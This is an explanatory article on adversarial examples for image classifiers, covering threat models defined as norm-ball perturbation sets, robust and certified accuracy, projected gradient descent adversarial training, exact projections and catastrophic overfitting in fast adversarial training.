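# Why provable defences and adversarial training of image classifiers need a mathematically defined threat model

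## Adversarial examples and the threat model as a set of allowed images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In image classification, the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Robustness*, a 2018 conference tutorial by Mądry and Kolter, shows a photograph that a neural network labels "pig" with 91% confidence. After they add a faint pattern of noise, multiplied by 0.005, the same network labels the result "airliner" with 99% confidence. The noise looks random, but an attacker computes it from the network's parameters.

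Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces them to theoretical work from 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found that an attacker could produce them for neural networks by following gradients. Researchers then proposed many defences, but later attacks broke many of these, often because the original tests had used a weak attacker.

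Two principled approaches have held up better. Adversarial training trains the classifier on the worst altered images that an attack can find. Provable, or certified, defences come with a method for proving that no permitted alteration changes the classifier's output. Both start from a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and may do, and both need the permitted alterations to be defined as an exact set of images.

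### The classifier, the loss and the margin

The running example is CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. Image files store each number as an integer from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1, the pixel range. An image is then a point x in the box [0,1]^d, with d = 3,072.

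A classifier is a function f from this box to a list of scores, one for each class. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), a paper on measuring robustness, writes it as f: [0,1]^d → ℝ^C, where C is the number of classes. The classifier outputs the class with the highest score. If the true class of x is y, an adversarial example is an image x′ = x + δ, still inside the pixel range, that f assigns to a class other than y. The added δ is called the perturbation.

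The loss is a number that grows as the classifier does worse on an image. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. Cross-entropy is about 0.09 when that probability is 91% and 4.6 when it is 1%. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss. *Lecture 11* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack as holding the parameters fixed and adjusting the image to raise the loss.

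The margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class:

m(x, y) = f_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(x).

The margin is positive exactly when the output is correct (leaving ties aside). If the correct class, "cat", scores 5.0 and the next highest, "dog", scores 3.2, the margin is 1.8, and an attacker has to close that gap to succeed.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

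Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An attacker usually wants an image classifier to output either any wrong class (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong class (a targeted attack). The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues also covers attacks that make a machine-learning system unavailable to its users or extract private information. It classifies adversarial examples as evasion, in which the attacker changes the input to a trained model without changing the model itself.

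An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know everything about the model and its defence, to black-box, where they can at most send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between and might, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters. Few real attackers have white-box access, but Carlini and colleagues justify assuming it with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about its design is public. A classifier that resists white-box attackers also resists black-box ones, but the reverse does not follow.

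A threat model must limit what the attacker can do. An attacker with no restrictions could flip bits in the network's weights, or repaint the picture until it showed something else, and no defence of the classifier would help. The limit must also depend on the original picture. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that replacing a cat with a dog is not an attack on a classifier, since "dog" is then the right output. Researchers therefore define a set of allowed images around each clean image.

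*VoteAlign* (2026) gives a complete threat model for its detector of adversarial images, which is designed for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The attacker tries to make the classifier assign any wrong class to an image that it originally classified correctly. The attacker knows the classifier's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients. The attacker may change each pixel value by at most 3/255 and must keep it within the pixel range. The weights and the detector's settings stay fixed.

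The attacker's stated knowledge includes the classifier but not the detector, and the attacks in the paper try only to fool the classifier. Its detection rates therefore don't measure how well the detector would work against an attacker who also tried to evade it. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) restricts the perturbation in the same way but lets the attacker know the defence mechanism too. Two papers can thus allow the same images but test against attackers of very different strength.

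Of the three parts, capability is the one that becomes a mathematical object. For every clean image x it picks out a perturbation set S(x), containing all the images that the attacker may submit in place of x. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) makes this explicit by defining the attacker's limit as a function from an image to a subset of the space of images. An attack on x is then an optimisation problem:

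maximise loss(f(x′), y) over all x′ in S(x).

An attacker's knowledge affects how well they can solve this problem, but not which images are in S(x) or whether the classifier gets all of them right. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) makes a similar distinction for an attack that concentrates its changes on the pixels that matter most to the model: the threat model determines which perturbations are feasible, and the attack's ranking of pixels affects only which of these it selects.

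### Norm balls and their sizes

Most work on image classifiers uses a norm ball. A norm, written ‖δ‖, measures the size of a perturbation by a single number, and the norm ball contains every image within a distance ε of x. The number ε is the radius. The three usual norms are these:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, max |δ_i|.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line length, the square root of Σ δ_i².
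- ℓ1 is the total amount of change, Σ |δ_i|.

A point of the ball can lie outside the pixel range, for instance when a perturbation makes a white pixel brighter than white. Such a point is no image at all. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, stress that the effective threat model is therefore the ball cut down to the box:

S(x) = { x′ in [0,1]^d : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }.

The customary radii on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. These numbers look very different because each norm combines changes to pixel values differently. They can be compared by accounting for the 3,072 pixel values in each image.

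| Norm and radius | Most that one value can move | Most that all values can move by an equal amount | Greatest ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 1.74 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1, 12 | 1 | 0.004 | 3.46 |

In the first row, neither the ℓ∞ ball nor the ℓ2 ball contains the other. An attacker who moves every value by 8/255, or about 0.0314, produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.0314 × √3,072, or about 1.74. This is more than three times the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5, so the resulting image is outside the ℓ2 ball. An attacker restricted to the ℓ2 ball can move a single value by 0.5, which is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. The pixel range never prevents this, because every value between 0 and 1 can move by 0.5 in at least one direction.

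An ℓ2 ball would need a radius of 1.74 to contain the whole ℓ∞ ball, and that radius would let a single pixel value change from black to full brightness. A result for one norm at its usual radius therefore cannot replace a result for another.

The ℓ1 row shows the effect of the pixel range most clearly. Without the range, a budget of 12 would let one value move by 12, but the range limits that change to 1. The attacker can instead switch only twelve values from one end of the range to the other, which gives an ℓ2 length of √12, or about 3.46.

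Researchers can also combine limits. The set in *Don't Waste the Noise* contains the perturbations that keep the image within the pixel range, stay under a separate cap for each pixel value, and have an average absolute change of at most 4/255. This set is still defined by a short list of inequalities that a program can check, although it is no longer a plain ball.

### Robust accuracy, attacks and certificates

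Once S(x) is fixed, robustness becomes a number. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right at every point of their perturbation sets. For n test images x_i with true classes y_i,

robust accuracy = (1/n) × the number of i for which m(x′, y_i) > 0 for all x′ in S(x_i).

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, define the same quantity as a probability and call it astuteness, to distinguish it from mere constancy. A classifier that outputs "cat" for every picture is constant on every set but astute only on pictures of cats. Astuteness also depends on the radius ε, and *Adversarial Frontiers* argues for reporting it as a curve over ε because a single radius gives only one point.

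Robust accuracy has an exact definition, but no one can compute it by testing every allowed image. Under the usual ℓ∞ radius, each pixel value can stay the same or move by up to eight levels in either direction, which gives 17 possibilities. For an image with 3,072 values, the set can hold 17^3,072 stored images, roughly a 1 followed by 3,780 zeros. Researchers therefore bound robust accuracy from above and below.

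An attack searches the set of allowed images for one with a negative margin. Finding one proves that the classifier is not robust on that set. If the attack finds none, the classifier may be robust, or the search may have missed such an image. The empirical robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that survive the attacks tried, is therefore never below the true robust accuracy.

A certificate gives a lower bound on the margin over the whole set of allowed images. If that bound is above zero, no image in the set can change the output, whatever attack is used. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that a loose bound can fail to certify an image on which the classifier is robust. An early provable defence, presented in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017), has the same one-sided error. It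 detects every norm-bounded adversarial example but may also flag some harmless images. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that are correctly classified and have a certificate, is therefore never above robust accuracy.

If 500 of 1,000 test images survive every attack tried and 300 have certificates, robust accuracy is between 30% and 50%. Both figures must refer to the same S(x). If the attacks used an ℓ∞ ball and the certificates an ℓ2 ball, the figures would bound two different robust accuracies.

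### How far a linear score can fall

Adversarial training and provable defences both use the same calculation about linear functions. A linear score w·x = Σ w_i x_i has one weight for each pixel value. When the attacker adds δ to the image x, the score changes by w·δ, whatever x is. The calculation finds the lowest value of w·δ when ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Under ℓ∞ the attacker can choose each δ_i separately between −ε and ε. The score falls most when the attacker subtracts ε from each value with a positive weight and adds ε to each value with a negative weight. Each term then contributes −ε|w_i|, so the score falls by ε Σ|w_i| = ε‖w‖₁. Under ℓ2 the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the fall to ε‖w‖₂, and the attacker reaches that limit by moving in the direction opposite to w. Under ℓ1 the attacker does best by applying the whole change of ε to the value whose weight is largest in magnitude, which lowers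 the score by ε max|w_i| = ε‖w‖∞.

In each case the answer is ε times a norm of w, though not always the norm that measured δ. Mathematicians call it the dual norm, and define it as the largest value of w·δ over all δ of size at most 1. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Zhao gives the general statement, which follows from Hölder's inequality. If 1/p + 1/q = 1, then

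min over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of w·(x + δ) = w·x − ε‖w‖_q.

High dimension favours the attacker. Suppose all 3,072 weights have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. Then ‖w‖₁ is 30.72, ‖w‖₂ is about 0.55 and ‖w‖∞ is 0.01. At the usual radii, the score can fall by 0.96 under ℓ∞, by 0.28 under ℓ2 and by 0.12 under ℓ1. The fall is largest under ℓ∞ because the attacker can change every input value by the full radius at once, so the effects of many tiny weights add up.

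If the attacker chose at random whether to raise or lower each value by 8/255, most of the contributions to the score would cancel. The score would typically change by about 0.017, some 55 times less than in the worst case. This agrees with the experiments that Mądry and colleagues describe, in which random noise seldom produced adversarial examples but noise along a computed direction often did.

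The pixel range can only reduce the fall, since it only removes points from the set. Under ℓ1 it also changes the shape of the worst perturbation. Without the range, the attacker would move one value by 12, the usual radius. Croce and Hein show that with the range, the attacker goes through the values in order of weight and pushes each to the end of its range until the budget runs out. For a random image this changes more than 2ε values on average, so more than 24 at the usual radius.

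For a linear classifier, the calculation gives both a certificate and an attack. The margin between the true class y and another class j is a linear score with weights w_y − w_j, plus a constant that the attacker cannot affect. If that margin exceeds ε‖w_y − w_j‖_q for every j, no image in the ball can change the output. If it falls short for some j, the formula also gives a perturbation that changes the output, provided that the resulting image stays in the pixel range.

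Deep networks are not linear, so the two defences use the formula differently. Adversarial training applies it to the gradient of the loss, which describes the network well only near the current image, and gets a good direction to search in. Many provable defences first construct a linear function that lies below the margin everywhere in the set, then apply the formula to that function to get a guaranteed lower bound on the margin. Both need the norm and the radius as inputs to the formula.

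### From no set to every image

Robust accuracy has no value at all until someone fixes S(x), and two extreme choices show how much hangs on it.

If S(x) contains only x, the attacker can submit only the clean image, so robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. A classifier that gets every clean image right would then have perfect robust accuracy, even if it failed on every slightly altered image.

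Now let S(x) contain every possible image. If the classifier ever outputs two different classes, the attacker can submit an image with a wrong output for any test picture, so robust accuracy is zero. This is true even of a perfect classifier of photographs, because the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the output "dog" then counts as an error. Only a classifier that outputs the same class for every image can score above zero. With ten equally common classes, its robust accuracy is 10%, which is the maximum for any classifier.

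The useful sets lie in between. To see how large they can be, Yang and colleagues computed the ℓ∞ distance between every CIFAR-10 training image and its nearest neighbour of a different class. The smallest was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual radius of 0.031. They also proved that if images of different classes always lie at least 2r apart, some classifier is correct on every ball of radius r. This classifier assigns each image to the nearest class, which works because an image within r of a cat cannot be closer to a dog.

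At 8/255, these sets do not rule out full robust accuracy on the data. At 27/255, the sets around two training pictures of different classes, which are 54/255 apart, share the image halfway between them, so no classifier can be robustly correct on both. The measurement covers only the images in the collection, not others that a camera might produce, and the proof shows that a robust classifier exists without showing how to train one. Yang and colleagues found that the training methods of their time fell well short of full robust accuracy.

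### The claim, and four demands on a usable set

The extremes show that robustness needs some limit on the attacker, but not how exact that limit has to be. "Any change that a person would overlook" is also a limit, and it is closer to what most people want from a classifier. *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) makes the stronger claim that adversarial training, provable bounds and randomized smoothing (a certified method that takes a vote over noisy copies of the image) "require mathematically-defined perturbation sets".

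They meant it as a complaint, because they think real attacks, such as graffiti on traffic signs or patterned glasses worn to fool face recognition, are often virtually impossible to write down as equations. Their remedy was to learn S(x), the set of allowed images, from pairs of original and altered pictures, which still produces an explicit set.

Others have treated exactness as a strength. The first principle of Mądry's approach in *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens* is to state what a model should be secure against and what it may remain vulnerable to. A low worst-case loss over the set then means security against any attack inside it, including attacks that no one has invented yet. Carlini and colleagues add that a claim of robustness is often impossible to falsify without a threat model. Researchers have taken less care in choosing the set than in using it. In their tutorial,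 Mądry and Kolter call the question of which perturbations to allow important, but set it aside.

A usable set of allowed images should let us check whether an image belongs to it, search it, and bound it, and its images should keep their true class. A set can meet some of these requirements and fail others.

Checking membership means deciding, for a clean image x and a submitted image x′, whether x′ is in S(x). Without such a test, attacker and defender may never settle whether an attack broke the rules. For a norm ball, a program subtracts one image from the other, computes the norm and compares it with ε. If the rule instead allows "any change that a person would overlook", someone has to ask people, and they may disagree.

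Adversarial training has to search the set quickly for a high-loss image for every batch of training images. A list of permitted images could pass the membership test but be useless for this search if it gave no way to move from one permitted image to another with higher loss. Norm balls suit the search well because the gradient and the dual-norm formula together give a direction at every step.

A provable defence needs a guaranteed lower bound on the margin over the entire set of allowed images. Search alone can't provide this, because an attacker needs to find only one misclassified image, while a proof must cover every image in the set, including those no search would visit. When the set is a norm ball and the score is linear, the dual norm gives the bound exactly. For a deep network, the defence has to propagate the bound through every layer.

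The last requirement is that every image in S(x) has the same true class as x. If an image has a different true class, a correct output for it counts as an error, and a defence can train the classifier to misclassify it or certify that the classifier does so. Calculations with norms cannot establish that the true classes match. Carlini and colleagues describe the match as an assumption behind the use of small perturbations, and Rando and colleagues call the norm a proxy for visual similarity. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the assumption looks safe for most pictures because a shift of eight levels out of 255 rarely hides what a photograph shows, but it becomes less safe as the radius grows.

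## Adversarial training: the set as the projection step

Adversarial training searches the perturbation set of each training image for an image with a high loss, then trains the classifier on that image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave the method its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They took it from robust optimisation, the study of decisions that hold up in the worst case a stated set allows. They trace the field's roots to the statistician Abraham Wald.

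### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a low average loss on clean images. Adversarial training looks for parameters that give a low average loss on the worst permitted images:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of loss(f_θ(x′), y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack problem from the previous section. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images that the attack produces. S(x) appears only under the maximum. If S(x) contains only x, the maximum has a single candidate and the formula reduces to ordinary training.

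A low maximum loss means that the classifier is secure against every attack inside the set S(x). With cross-entropy, a maximum below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) is low enough, because the classifier then gives the true class a probability above one half on every image in S(x) and so classifies them all correctly.

No one can compute that maximum exactly for a deep network, because the loss has many separate peaks inside the set. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running a gradient attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few images. The peaks they found were far apart but nearly equal in height. They concluded that gradient attacks get close to the maximum, but accepted that isolated higher peaks might exist, so the trained network has no certificate.

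Training lowers the inner maximum by following its gradient with respect to θ. Danskin's theorem shows that this gradient can be computed by finding the worst image, holding it fixed, and taking the gradient of the loss at that image. Deep networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, because their loss is not smooth everywhere and the attack may stop at a local peak. On the second problem, Mądry and colleagues point out that a local peak is still the true maximum over some smaller set S′ inside S(x), so the update is correct for S′. How much of S(x) the attack covers matters a great deal in practice.

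### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The usual attack inside the training loop is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (Here it climbs the loss, but the name has stuck.) For each batch of training images, the program does the following:

1. Pick a random starting point in the ball around each clean image x.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and move a short distance α in the direction that g and the norm together determine.
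3. If the new point lies outside S(x), replace it with the nearest point inside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Treat the final image as an ordinary training example with the label y, and update the network's weights.

The direction in step 2 comes from the calculation for linear scores in the previous section, with g in place of the weights. Under ℓ∞, every pixel value moves by α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Under ℓ2, the image moves a distance α along g. Under ℓ1, changing only the value with the largest gradient would take too many steps, so attacks change a group of values with large gradients at once.

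For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of 2/255 and a radius of 8/255. Seven steps in one direction add up to 14/255, so an attack without the projection step could easily leave the ball. They did not restart the attack within a batch, because each image gets a new random start each time it comes up in training.

This procedure uses the norm and the radius only in the random start, the step and the projection. Training for robustness to a different set therefore requires rewriting those three lines, but not the weight update or the rest of the training code.

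### Three projections of one step

The projection of a point u onto S(x) is the image x′ in S(x) that minimises ‖x′ − u‖₂. "Nearest" refers to ordinary straight-line distance, even when the set itself is an ℓ∞ or ℓ1 ball. Write v = u − x for the total change so far. Leaving the pixel range aside for a moment, the projections onto the three balls are:

- For ℓ∞, clip each v_i to the interval from −ε to ε.
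- For ℓ2, multiply v by ε/‖v‖₂ if its length exceeds ε, and otherwise leave it alone.
- For ℓ1, if the sizes |v_i| add up to more than ε, subtract the same amount λ from each, set any that would go below zero to zero, and choose λ so that the rest add up to ε. Sorting the sizes makes λ quick to find.

Suppose an image has three pixel values, x = (0.50, 0.95, 0.20), and the radius is 0.1. A gradient step lands on u = (0.65, 1.08, 0.12), so the changes from x are +0.15, +0.13 and −0.08.

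| Norm | After projection onto the ball | After clipping to the pixel range |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.60, 1.05, 0.12) | (0.60, 1.00, 0.12) |
| ℓ2 | (0.57, 1.01, 0.16) | (0.57, 1.00, 0.16) |
| ℓ1 | (0.56, 0.99, 0.20) | (0.56, 0.99, 0.20) |

Under ℓ∞, the first two changes shrink to 0.10 and the third is already small enough. Clipping to the pixel range then lowers 1.05 to 1.00. Under ℓ2, the change has length 0.214, so each component is multiplied by 0.467. Under ℓ1, the sizes add up to 0.36, and subtracting λ = 0.09 from each, with negative results set to zero, leaves 0.06, 0.04 and 0.

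The same step produces a different training image under each of the three sets. The difference is clearest in the third pixel value, where projection onto the ℓ∞ set keeps the full change, projection onto the ℓ2 set halves it and projection onto the ℓ1 set removes it.

Clipping twice gives the exact projection under ℓ∞, because the ball and the pixel range both limit each value separately. Under ℓ2 it gives only an approximation. The clipped point in the table is 0.094 from x, slightly less than the radius, and the exact projection is about (0.58, 1.00, 0.16). The difference is small here but can be large under ℓ1.

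### Why the ℓ1 ball and the pixel range belong together

If the step from the same x lands on (0.60, 1.10, 0.20), the changes are +0.10, +0.15 and 0. Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball of the same radius reduces them to +0.025, +0.075 and 0, which puts the second value at 1.025. Clipping that value to 1.00 removes a third of its change. The attack ends at (0.525, 1.00, 0.20), an ℓ1 distance of 0.075 from x, although the radius allows 0.1.

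The exact projection onto the intersection of the ball and the pixel range gives (0.55, 1.00, 0.20). The second value reaches the pixel limit of 1.00, and the budget left over from it goes to the first value, so the attack uses its whole budget.

Croce and Hein proved that, in general, the shortcut of projecting onto the ball and then clipping never ends further from x in ℓ1 distance than the exact projection, and under mild conditions it ends strictly closer. The shortcut therefore makes parts of S(x) near its surface hard for the attack to reach. This effect is strongest when each step changes few pixel values. In their simulations with fewer than about 50 changed values, the exact projection stayed on the surface of the ball while the shortcut landed deep inside. SLIDE, an earlier ℓ1 version of PGD, falls within this range, changing 31 values per step on CIFAR-10. The exact projection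 takes essentially no longer to compute, because both methods need only a sort.

When they swapped the exact projection into existing attacks and changed nothing else, almost all of the attacks became stronger. Their own attack also adapts the step size and the number of values it changes. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ2 perturbations, SLIDE left 35.1% of test images correctly classified after 100 steps, compared with 30.2% for the new attack. Relying on SLIDE alone would therefore have overstated the network's robustness by at least 4.9 percentage points, even though the stated threat model was the same.

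*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) keeps the ℓ1 budget and the pixel range and adds a third constraint, a cap on the change to any single value. The exact projection still has the same form: subtract a common λ from the sizes of the changes, clip each result to what the cap and pixel range allow, and adjust λ until the total fits the budget. The paper compares this with running an uncapped attack to the end and then clipping the result to the cap. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a cap of 16/255, projecting at every step raised the success rate of Croce and Hein's attack from 46.7% to 92.2%. For an attack that searches for the smallest successful change, the rate rose from 3.8% to 91.9%. Both procedures return images from the same set, but an attack that is clipped only at the end cannot use the lost budget elsewhere.

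They also found that a tighter cap sometimes made an attack more successful. Against one ImageNet model, the success rate rose from 63.5% without a cap to 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. The capped set lies inside the uncapped one, so the cap cannot have made the true worst case worse. The uncapped attack had missed adversarial images that were available to it.

*Don't Waste the Noise* shows a similar gap on another capped ℓ1 set. Across ten robust models, favouring the pixels that matter most to the classifier raised attack success by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points over the best comparable attack. After each step, the program applies the cap, then the pixel range, then the ℓ1 ball. In the small example above, that order would give (0.575, 0.975, 0.20), which uses the full budget but is not the nearest point.

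Sets based on other distances, such as Wasserstein distance or learned measures of visual similarity, need projections of their own.

### What a network learns from its set

Mądry and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. For MNIST they used an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 and 40 steps of size 0.01. With ordinary training, their network classified 99.2% of clean test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a single-step attack. With adversarial training, it classified 98.8% of clean images correctly and 89.3% under their strongest attack, which ran 100 steps of PGD from 20 starting points.

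CIFAR-10 proved harder. At a radius of 8/255, an ordinarily trained network's accuracy fell from 95.2% on clean images to 3.5% under 20 steps of PGD. The adversarially trained version scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under the same attack. A narrower network trained the same way scored 79.4% and 43.7%. Size mattered even more on MNIST, where the smallest networks assigned every image the same class after PGD training, although ordinary training worked for them. Later models have gone well beyond these figures.

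The MNIST network's weights show how closely it had adapted to the set of perturbations it was trained against. Only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer were active, and each had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter only passes on pixels brighter than some threshold. MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white. At a radius of 0.3, a black pixel can rise to 0.3 and a white one can fall to 0.7, so a threshold in between cancels the attacker's changes. The network learned these filters through adversarial training. When the researchers tried to build such features by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

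A threshold of this kind suits one radius. At 0.5 an attacker can turn the whole picture a uniform grey, so no classifier can tell what it showed. Mądry and colleagues found that the network was at least as accurate at radii below 0.3 as at 0.3, but that its accuracy dropped sharply at slightly larger radii. The network also seemed to resist ℓ2 attacks with a radius as large as 4.5, which can confuse people too, but that result rests on PGD alone. A threshold filter has zero gradient for every pixel below the threshold, so PGD may have had no direction to follow and missed successful attacks.

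Croce and Hein's measurements on CIFAR-10 show more clearly what happens under a different norm. They ran an ℓ1 version of AutoAttack, a fixed group of four attacks, on networks that other researchers had trained for ℓ∞ or ℓ2 and one they had trained themselves for ℓ1 at radius 12. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test images that each network classified correctly.

| Norm used in training | Clean images | ℓ1 attack, radius 8 | ℓ1 attack, radius 12 |
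|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 88.7 | 16.0 | 4.9 |
| ℓ2 | 91.5 | 44.2 | 26.9 |
| ℓ1 | 87.1 | 70.6 | 60.3 |

The three networks differ in accuracy by less than five points on clean images, but by 55 points under the ℓ1 attack at radius 12. Their order is what the shapes of the sets would suggest. Training in an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 never includes a pixel value changed from 0 to 1, while the ℓ1 attacker can make twelve such changes. An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 allows one value to change by half that much, and networks trained on ℓ2 do better, though still badly. Networks trained on several norms at once came out between the ℓ2 and ℓ1 rows. Network size cannot explain the result, because the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 networks share an architecture and the ℓ1 network is smaller.

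The table is the best evidence here that the projection set determines what a network learns. All three networks went through adversarial training, but we can infer little from that alone about how any of them will do against a given attacker.

### A radius in the wrong units, and a missing pixel range

Many image classifiers normalise their input by subtracting each colour channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which is about 0.25 on CIFAR-10. If a program adds the perturbation after this step but keeps the radius at 8/255, each original pixel value can change by at most about 8/255 × 0.25 = 2/255, a quarter of the intended radius.

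If the same code trains and tests the network, the only sign of the problem is surprisingly high robust accuracy. Converting the finished adversarial images back to pixel values and measuring the largest change will reveal the problem. Shirian and colleagues avoid it by making normalisation the first layer of the classifier, so that the attack and all its limits work on values between 0 and 1.

Normalisation also changes the pixel range to roughly −2 to 2. A program that still clips to [0, 1] would raise every darker-than-average value to the average, which would noticeably reduce clean accuracy.

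Leaving out the pixel range can make the reported robust accuracy too low or too high. In the first worked example, the ℓ∞ step would produce the value 1.05, which no image file can hold. If training includes such points, the network is partly trained on inputs that no attacker can submit. A test that counts them as successful attacks reports too low a robust accuracy for the stated set. If the tester ignores the range during the search and clips only the final image, clipping removes part of the perturbation, and the reported accuracy can be too high. Printing the smallest and largest values in the adversarial images reveals the first error, but finding the second requires reading the attack code.

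### Catastrophic overfitting

Even with the right set and projection, training can fail if the attack searches only a small part of the set. This happens most often when researchers try to save time. Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) timed more than twenty faster methods on identical networks. On CIFAR-10, multi-step PGD training took about 6,950 seconds, and single-step training took about 2,000.

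The single-step attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It moves every pixel value by the full radius in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient, so it always lands on a corner of the ℓ∞ ball. The ball around a CIFAR-10 image has 2^3,072 corners as well as all its interior points, and the network trains on one corner per image in each pass through the data.

Mądry and colleagues had already trained a wide CIFAR-10 network with FGSM. It scored 90.3% on clean images and 95.1% on images altered by FGSM, but 0.0% under PGD at the same radius. Higher accuracy under attack than on clean images is a sign that something has gone wrong. In lecture notes the following year, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) strongly discouraged using FGSM for either attack or defence.

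Researchers now call this failure catastrophic overfitting. It usually happens suddenly, partway through a training run that had been going well. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a network that had collapsed after training at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of other sizes. Its accuracy stayed high for a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply for a step of 2/255. An image 2/255 away lies well inside the ball of radius 8/255, so the network was not robust on the set it had supposedly been trained on. They call this epsilon overfitting, meaning that the network has learned to lower the loss for perturbations near the size used in training, but not for smaller ones.

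They also propose an early warning of collapse, which compares the gradient at the start of the attack step with the gradient at the end. The two point in the same direction if the loss is close to linear in between, and they stop doing so shortly before a collapse. In one run, the measure began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. The comparison adds almost no computation, because training computes both gradients anyway.

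Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse in finer detail. Accuracy under ten steps of PGD, measured once per epoch (one pass through the training data), fell from 45% to 0.5% between consecutive epochs. Pan then repeated the run, saving the weights every 100 batches. Across the critical 100 batches, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Someone watching only clean accuracy and the training attack would have thought the run was improving.

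Pan compared the network's current weights with their running average over recent training, which stayed robust throughout, and tested mixtures of the two. After the collapse, moving from the average to the current weights removed 69% to 77% of the robustness, while the training loss varied by at most 7.5%. Pan's explanation is that the training loss is nearly flat in that direction, so it does not push the weights back towards the robust region. This fits the min-max objective, in which the loss is the maximum over all of S(x). That maximum would have risen steeply, but single-step training computes the loss at only one corner of the set.

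*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a second account, which likens the failure to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that switches a network's behaviour. On this view, the network learns to recognise the perturbation itself as a trigger and relies on it instead of the picture. The two accounts are compatible, because this one describes what the network responds to and the first describes why training does not correct it.

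Most remedies make the attack cover more of the set or keep the loss smooth between the points it visits. A random start before the single step was among the first to work, but its results still varied widely between runs in Pan and Yao's comparison, with a mean accuracy of 43.1% under AutoAttack and a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Penalising differences between nearby gradients raised accuracy to 48.0%, but training took about 5,600 seconds, which used up most of the time that single-step training was meant to save.

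Another remedy draws the random start from a region wider than the ball and skips the clipping to the ball, so some training images lie outside S(x). It scored 47.8%, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. The training method in *SORA* likewise clips only to the pixel range. A network can therefore become robust on the set even if some of its training images lie outside it. Both methods still depend on a set, since the radius determines the size of the noise or the step, and the final test uses S(x).

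Pan tried to repair collapses by resetting the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images fell more than 8 points below its best value. He combined this with a strong single-step method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. With the reset, none of four runs collapsed, and their mean score under AutoAttack was 50.5%, level with the best multi-step training in the benchmark. Pan acknowledges that the evidence is thin, because four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also fails for plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights eventually lose their robustness too. With a limit of 10 points instead of 8, one run reset an epoch too late and finished at 7.9%.

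Detecting a collapse requires an attack sufficiently stronger than the one used in training. In Pan's collapsed network, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD broke the network. One of his failed runs still scored high under ten-step PGD on held-out images after it had lost its robustness on the test set.

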